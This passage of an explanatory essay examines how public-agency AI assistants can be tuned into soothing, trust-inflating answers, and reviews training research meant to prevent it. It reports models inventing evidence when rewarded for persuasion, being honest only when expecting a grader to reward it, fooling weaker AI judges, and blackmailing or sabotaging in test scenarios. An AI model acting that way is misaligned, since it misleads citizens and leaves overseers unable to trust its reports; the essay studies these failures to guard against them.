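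The late version could look like the most honest version or the least honest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. An assistant might likewise pass a developer's honesty tests because it has learned that developers reward honesty, then behave differently once an agency tells it that trust scores are what count. Nobody has tested whether this happens. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they used, mostly coding, and the versions they tested were not the o3 that the public used.

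### Three ways an agency can end up with a soothing assistant

The problem has three sources: the developer's training, the operator's instructions, and the routine work of staff who adjust the prompt to improve their figures. The table shows how to recognise each.

| Source | What happens | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| General training | The model arrives with a habit of reassuring people | It reassures them even with a neutral system prompt |
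| The operator's instructions | An official tells it to build trust or stay positive | The reassurance fades when somebody deletes the instruction |
| Adjustment by staff | A team keeps whichever wording scores best | The answers grow more soothing from one version of the prompt to the next, and no single line explains it |

The model's tendencies and the staff's preferences can add up. A model that tends slightly toward reassurance gives staff plenty of soothing answers to choose from. If the agency also passes its users' ratings to the developer for training, the team's preferences could influence the next model.

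Evidence about the first source is the hardest to apply to a government assistant in late 2026. The models in the experiments on human approval and user ratings are small and old, and developers have since worked on honesty, as GPT-5.2's near-total refusal to promote conspiracy theories suggests. But the problem has appeared in a major product. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about flattery. No published study appears to have followed a real public service as it tuned its assistant on satisfaction or trust scores, so it is not known how often this produces engineered confidence, or how much.

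### Tuning to the dashboard

The third source is a series of small changes made to raise satisfaction scores, which can produce engineered confidence without a training run or any intent to deceive. A team at the benefits agency, for example, might shorten the assistant's answers in January. In March it adds a line saying that the agency understands how stressful an appeal can be. In May the team notices that people who see how often tribunals overturn the agency's decisions give lower ratings, so it moves those figures to a linked page. Each change is easy to defend. By the end of the year, the assistant tells claimants how much the agency cares and hardly ever mentions the tribunal figures.

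Better testing can make engineered confidence more likely. Suppose 64% of claimants would be satisfied with a candid answer and 70% with a soothing one. If the team collects 50 ratings of each, the soothing answer will come out ahead about three times in four, so the team will sometimes keep the candid one by chance. With 500 ratings of each, the soothing answer will come out ahead about 98% of the time.

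Another problem is that the agency asks for a rating when the conversation ends, weeks or months before the claimant's appeal succeeds or fails and she learns whether the answer was any good. Someone who felt reassured and never appealed may never find out. Trust scores have the same weakness, and they are also harder to give accurately. A claimant can judge whether she understood the answer, but she has very little evidence about whether the agency deserves her trust.

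That difference suggests it is safer to tune on scores for things claimants can judge, such as whether they found the right form or understood what to send. A version that scores better on those questions probably is better. In the formula, a and b are far apart for such scores. A team that used them could still drop the tribunal's figures because they confused people, but not because they were discouraging.

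### A simulation in which trust has to be earned

Public bodies can sometimes benefit from software that takes citizens' trust into account. In *Do You Trust the Process?*, Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025) simulated an aid organisation that distributes goods such as solar panels or cooking stoves to 15 households over 25 rounds. Software learned how to share out a limited budget. Each household accepted what it was offered with a probability equal to its trust, so a distrusted organisation could not help many people.

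After each round, trust changed according to this rule, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8 × service received + 0.2 × perceived fairness)

Service received is the average quality of what the household has accepted so far, and perceived fairness depends on how equally the household and its neighbours have done. For example, if a household has trust of 0.6 and perceives fairness of 0.9, its trust rises to 0.67 if its service is 0.7 and falls to 0.47 if its service is 0.2. The weight of its original trust halves every round, so after five rounds only about 3% of that weight is left, and the household's trust depends almost entirely on how the organisation behaves.

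The researchers rewarded the software for the quality of service, the number of households served and the money left over, and they varied the weight of each. Trust was not part of the reward. When saving money carried the most weight, the software scored well by giving people almost nothing, and trust collapsed. An organisation looking only at its own score would have seen a success.

Telling the software each household's initial trust did not reliably help the community. When the organisation valued service and savings equally and trust started low, this information improved the organisation's score but not fairness or final trust. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the software stopped offering services to distrustful households. In another version, the software had to estimate trust from who accepted and who refused services. Its estimates were more cautious, and in most cases it shared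 services more fairly and ended with higher trust, though the organisation scored lower. A penalty for serving fewer than half of the households also raised fairness and trust, except when the organisation strongly prioritised saving money. In that case, the software provided a small amount of service, distributed unevenly, and both fairness and trust fell.

The simulation is small, and the researchers chose the weights in the trust rule themselves, so its numbers can't be used to predict what would happen in a real agency. It is useful because the software could raise trust only by providing better or fairer service. Suppose it could also send each household a free, comforting message that added 0.1 to its trust. More households would accept what they were offered, the organisation's score would tend to rise, and the software would probably learn to send the message however bad the service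 was. An assistant that talks to citizens can always send such a message. An agency could therefore reasonably use estimates of trust to decide where to send advisers or which office to inspect, but using them to choose the assistant's words would be much riskier.

Even in the simulation, some trust was unearned. Households with no neighbours stayed relatively trusting although they received little, because they never saw anyone treated better. Under the rule, such a household would settle at a trust of 0.2 if it received nothing. A claimant who knows nobody else who has appealed similarly has no one to compare their treatment with.

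## How can a model be trained against it?

A developer that wants to prevent engineered confidence has to change what training rewards. Suppose a benefits agency decides 60% of appeals on time, and a claimant who knows nothing about its record expects 50%. Let b be the share she expects after talking to the agency's assistant, and θ (the Greek letter theta) the true share. A developer could reward b itself, so that the assistant scores higher the more punctual she thinks the agency is. Or the developer could penalise the distance between her belief and the truth:

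penalty = (b − θ)²

| What the assistant does | Her belief afterwards | Score if training rewards b | Penalty if training uses (b − θ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out punctuality | 50% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Reports the true figure | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reassures her warmly | 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Warm reassurance gets the highest score if training rewards b, but its penalty is nine times the penalty for leaving the subject out. Training with the penalty also discourages the assistant from running down a decent agency, since lowering her belief to 30% would bring the same 0.09 penalty as reassurance.

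This objective combines known parts. No published training run appears to have targeted trust in an institution, either to raise it or to make it accurate. But researchers have trained models on rewards that closely resemble each of these goals, mostly in simulated trials, sales talks and quizzes.

### Why the distance is squared

Forecasters call the squared distance the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. The developer can therefore use it without knowing θ, by scoring beliefs against individual appeals and counting an appeal decided on time as 1 and a late one as 0. A belief of 60% then receives an average penalty of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²), and a belief of 90% receives 0.33. The difference is again 0.09, so training still favours the accurate belief.

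The plain distance between a claimant's belief and the outcome would not work here. Two in five appeals will be late, so the distance averages 0.48 for claimants who believe their chance of an on-time decision is 60%, 0.42 for those who believe it is 90% and 0.40 for those who are certain. An assistant trained to minimize this distance would learn to make every claimant certain of an on-time decision.

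### What happens when belief is the reward

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for changing a listener's mind. Each model played the prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, while another model played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the facts it invented. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's support for conviction rose over three rounds.

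When the juror started out only 10% in favour of conviction, training increased the average rise in the juror's support from 49 points to 86 for one model and from 37 to 86 for the other. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more with this sceptical juror than with a neutral one. If a benefits assistant learned the same habit, the most sceptical claimants would get the most invented reassurance. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger rises in belief, so the models could have improved without lying, but the reward did not favour honesty.

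In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this kind of reward more effective by reading a simulated listener's internal state after every message and rewarding the persuader for moving it. Their model gained full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations on subjects such as health care and financial advice, compared with 25.8% for the best ordinary model.

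*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the training run closest to using the (b − θ)² penalty. A model tried to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house with five features. The researchers estimated what the buyer believed about each feature after the conversation, and penalised the model for the distance between those beliefs and the truth. They used the distance itself rather than its square, which was safe because each feature was either true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, while the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.49.

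It scored lower on the selling task, 0.40 instead of 0.53. An honest seller should expect to lose some viewings, because some buyers would have come only if they believed the house had a garage. Measuring beliefs also seems to capture what people mean by deception. It correlated more strongly with human ratings of the conversations (0.79) than counting false statements did (0.61), which is encouraging for catching paltering, the use of true statements to mislead.

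### Training a model to consider its listener

A model can also learn to sound only as sure as it should. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had a model answer each trivia question ten times. A second model played a listener who did not know the answer, and accepted or rejected each reply according to how confident it sounded. The software hid the answer in each reply so that the listener would not rely on its own knowledge. Training then favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected. Rejected right answers ranked lower, and accepted wrong answers ranked lowest.

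Five people then judged answers to about 80 questions from each version of one model. They accepted 84% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones from the model before training, and 81% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones after training. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.1. The test was small, and trivia is much easier to check than an agency's conduct, but a public body should want this result, because people got better at telling which answers to trust and still accepted nearly as many of the right ones.

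The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and sounded more authoritative when it was right. An authoritative tone is normally a trust cue, but here it was also evidence that the answer was right. However, training raised the share of questions the model left unanswered from under 1% to 25%. On a separate test built around common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The model could also be rude, adding "Duh" after correctly naming the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

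*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the (b − θ)² objective by scoring a probability instead of a yes or no. The model wrote a paragraph on a subject, and a simulated reader used it to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a related question. Its reward depended on the probability the reader gave the true answer, under another proper scoring rule. The model learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Human readers' estimates were much better calibrated with its text than with text from a model trained only to be factual, and no less accurate. The behaviour carried over to short biographies, which the training had not included.

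Later work has often scored the model's own confidence instead of the reader's. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes one such method, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula, which awards 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and that result. This takes fewer resources because it needs no listener. But a public body needs the claimant's belief to be accurate, and an assistant could correctly state that 60% of appeals are on time in a tone that leaves the claimant 90% sure that hers is.

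### Two records for one agency

A model could score perfectly on (b − θ)² without learning to use evidence. If every training example described an agency that is on time in 60% of cases, the model could learn a tone that leaves listeners 60% confident that the agency will be on time. Their trust would be correct but unwarranted, because the model would keep using the same tone even after the agency got worse.

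The developer prevents this by writing two versions of each example and adding their penalties together. The versions differ only in the agency's record of deciding appeals on time, which is 90% in one and 50% in the other.

| How the assistant answers | Belief when the record is 90% | Belief when the record is 50% | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothes everyone | 90% | 90% | 0.16 |
| Sounds moderately positive to everyone | 70% | 70% | 0.08 |
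| Follows the record | 90% | 50% | 0 |

An assistant that leaves the same impression in both versions gets a penalty of at least 0.08, whatever that impression is. In effect, this trains the model on the auditor's record swap. As in an audit, the developer should also include examples with no record and pairs that differ only in how the record is worded. Both answers in such a pair should leave the same impression.

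Wei and colleagues built roughly this kind of data for a different purpose. They took items of trial evidence and either changed one checkable detail or reworded the item without changing its meaning, then trained their models to tell true evidence from false. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics in their speeches as before. So training has to reward the answer that the claimant reads, because teaching an assistant to recognise which record is worse would not be enough.

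### Obeying the honest part of an instruction

An operator's instruction to build trust is often partly reasonable. Suppose a system prompt reads, "Build trust in the agency. Explain our safeguards and reassure people that appeals are fair." The agency's documents cover its punctuality and the tribunal's results, but not whether its staff are impartial. A claimant asks whether the agency will treat her appeal fairly. The table gives three invented answers.

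| Answer | What happens to the instruction |
|---|---|
| "You're in safe hands. Experienced, impartial staff review every appeal, and we decide 94% of them on time." | The assistant obeys all of it, and makes a claim that no document supports |
| "I can't promise that. Last year claimants took 3,000 of our decisions to an independent tribunal, which overturned 1,600. You can go there too if we turn you down. You have until 14 May to appeal to us, and a free adviser can help." | The assistant explains a real safeguard and gives the record, but does not call appeals fair |
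| "The agency has told me to reassure you, so don't believe anything I tell you about appeals." | The assistant rejects the honest part along with the dishonest part, and she still doesn't know her deadline |

The model should be trained to give the second answer. If the tribunal had overturned only 100 of the 3,000 decisions, the same principle would justify a much more reassuring answer.

Showing a model many good answers may not be enough. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways to stop a model from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. Training on about 10,000 similar conversations in which the model behaved well only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1%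 with nearly three times as much of this data. A set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size of that larger set did about as well, although in these the users faced the ethical dilemmas and the model only advised them.

For the benefits assistant, this suggests training on examples that explain why the sentence about impartial staff is unsupported, rather than examples that just leave it out. The evidence is indirect, because blackmail is much more obviously wrong than flattering one's employer, and a model might learn to avoid blackmail without learning to recognize the flattery.

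Developers can also train a model to apply principles that it receives only at deployment. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against a list of principles, and revise it if necessary. They tested the models on principles not used in training. An AI judge preferred the trained models' answers to those from ordinary system prompting in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons.

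An agency could give such a model the principle "Do not describe our performance without giving the figures", and an auditor could read the model's written criticism of its drafts. But a model that follows principles better will also be better at following "Reassure people that appeals are fair". Bell and colleagues found that openly harmful principles did not undo a model's safety training, but an agency's wish for trust is not openly harmful, so that finding offers little reassurance here.

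### When raters cannot check the facts

Some training methods make up for what raters don't know by getting the information from the model itself, or from a rival.

One approach is to train models to own up. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them when asked. The models became more likely to confess to hidden goals, even under pressure to conceal them, in quite different tests involving sabotage. If this carried over to public services, an auditor could ask an assistant whether it had left out anything unfavourable to the agency, and would at least learn where to look.

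But a confession works only if the model can recognise what it did. As Wei and colleagues trained their models to persuade, the models became worse at recognising evidence they had invented, especially when asked mid-trial. An assistant that had come to treat the agency's brochure as fact would have no reason to confess to repeating its claims.

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes this as a prover-verifier game, which Kirchner and colleagues used in 2024 to make solutions easier to follow. A small model with access to the agency's documents could confirm "94% of appeals were on time", but it would find no support for "our staff are impartial". This could work well against unsupported claims but would do little against paltering, because the checker would confirm the punctuality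 figure even when it is used to mislead.

Debate might catch the omission. One AI answers, another argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge decides. In a debate about the claimant's question, the critic could point out that the assistant left out the tribunal's figures. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems, where they knew the right answers but hid them from the judge. When a model trained alone against a weaker AI judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. When a critic was added, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% instead of 72.6%) and held up as training continued.

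The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A critic like that in a benefits service might train the assistant to concede every complaint against the agency.

People also seem to judge better when they hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two AIs raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. An agency's assistant is normally a single AI of this kind. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's arguments gave less well-calibrated final answers than people who did not.

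Debate helped AI judges, which do most of the grading in training, less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. Debate also can't supply missing facts. If nobody has counted how often staff read the medical evidence, neither side can tell the judge, and the judge should reward the answer that says the number is unknown.

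### What an agency can do without training

Most agencies buy a model and cannot retrain it, but they choose its instructions. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) contains good examples of instructions to avoid. To study trust between AI models, it used system prompts that told a model to establish a connection through empathy, compliments, or sharing feelings of its own ("I've actually been feeling kind of overwhelmed lately"). All of these would work equally well for an unreliable agency.

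A better prompt for the benefits assistant might read: "When someone asks how well we do something, give the latest figure, its date and its source. If we have no figure, say so. Do not call our staff or decisions fair, careful or expert unless a document reports evidence of it." This prompt passes the disclosure test because an official could publish it without weakening its effect.

Models do not always follow such prompts, however. In the house-selling task, one model scored 0.75 for misleading the buyer when instructed to be truthful, no better than the 0.67 it scored without that instruction. Another improved from 0.48 to 0.33. When Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors a full list of honest and dishonest tactics, dishonest and coercive tactics became 6% to 14% less common at first, but the benefit faded once training rewarded persuasion. Sometimes a model wrote in its private reasoning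 that a tactic was forbidden just before using it.

It is safer to take the choice away from the model. Whenever a claimant asks about appeals, ordinary software could attach a fixed box with the number of appeals, the share decided on time, the tribunal's results and the date of the figures. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote, recommends expandable boxes that explain the chatbot's data, workings, developers and risks. It also suggests validation by outside bodies that people already trust. Those boxes would describe the chatbot, so an agency would have to add its own record. An outside body's name should appear only if that body checked something, because the name alone is not evidence of reliability.

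The agency can also measure success by how accurate people's beliefs are instead of whether they trust it. It could ask, "Out of 100 appeals, how many do you think we decide on time?" and calculate (b − θ)² for each person, where b is their answer and θ is the true figure, both written as proportions. It should calculate this penalty for each person before averaging, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the true figure is 60, and half of claimants answer 30 and half answer 90, the average answer is exactly right, but everyone is 30 points out and the average penalty is 0.09. Staff who test several drafts of an answer could keep the one with the lowest average penalty, which gives some of the benefit of the training objective without any training.

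### How these methods can fail

Most of the training methods depend on simulated listeners, who may not react as citizens do. If a simulated claimant doesn't respond to a gentle voice, training will never penalise the assistant for using one to soothe real people. Abdulhai and colleagues modelled a naive listener who takes each stated fact as probably true. Told that 94% of appeals are decided on time, this listener would believe the figure but might not conclude that the agency is careful, which is the conclusion that misleads real claimants. The developer would have to score the listener's belief about how often the decisions are right.

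Developers who check only the assistant's results will not detect a bad simulation. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested simulated customers in service tasks and found that in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained simulators to write replies that a judge could not distinguish from a real user's. Both AI and human judges found the results more lifelike. But a simulator can learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses, and it may write like a claimant without responding to reassurance as she would. Developers should therefore check the simulated beliefs against those of real people, including some who have been through an appeal.

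The record can also be wrong. Suppose the agency reports that it is on time in 80% of cases, but the true figure is 60% once the appeals it sent back for more information are counted. Training would then reward the assistant for making claimants 20 points too confident. Even with accurate figures, an agency that scored only beliefs about punctuality would get an assistant that could still flatter it on everything else. Records also change, so the training should teach the model to read whatever record it has rather than memorise one.

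A model may behave well only in situations that resemble its training. After training on scenarios similar to Anthropic's blackmail tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. They warn that training on material close to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it. If a developer trains an assistant on paired records about late appeals, an auditor should test it on something else, such as lost files or rude staff. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 also raise the concern that a model may be honest only because it expects its grader to reward honesty.

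Penalties for bad tactics can leave the subtler ones in place. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 dishonest or coercive tactics that an AI judge found in a trial. A tactic that the judge noticed therefore had to raise the juror's belief by more than 30 points to be worth using, but one that it missed carried no penalty. Such tactics became less than half as common. Coercion fell most, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. This is a drawback for a public body, whose assistant is much more likely to distort than to threaten. Wei and colleagues got the best compromise by first training the model on a stronger model's honest speeches and then applying the penalties, which made it both more persuasive and more honest.

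This is an argument for penalising the listener's error rather than a list of tactics. A new trick would still incur the (b − θ)² penalty if the simulated listener fell for it.

Finally, a model can learn to express too much doubt. The ranking used in *LACIE* treats wrongly accepting an answer as worse than wrongly rejecting one. That is sensible for trivia, but in a benefits service it could produce an assistant that hedges about a deadline it has been given, or lists a sound agency's few mistakes to someone already afraid to apply. The choice of judge also matters. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), one lenient AI judge accepted 70% to 80% of a model's answers before training, many of them wrong, and models trained with it learned to answer everything. The researchers also tried stricter settings and counted how often a trained model replied "I don't know" to questions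 it had answered correctly before.

An agency could keep a similar count by asking the assistant, before and after any change, a hundred questions that the agency's documents clearly answer, half of them about things the agency does well. If the assistant starts hedging about the appeal deadline, or stops mentioning that 94% of appeals are on time, the correction has gone too far.
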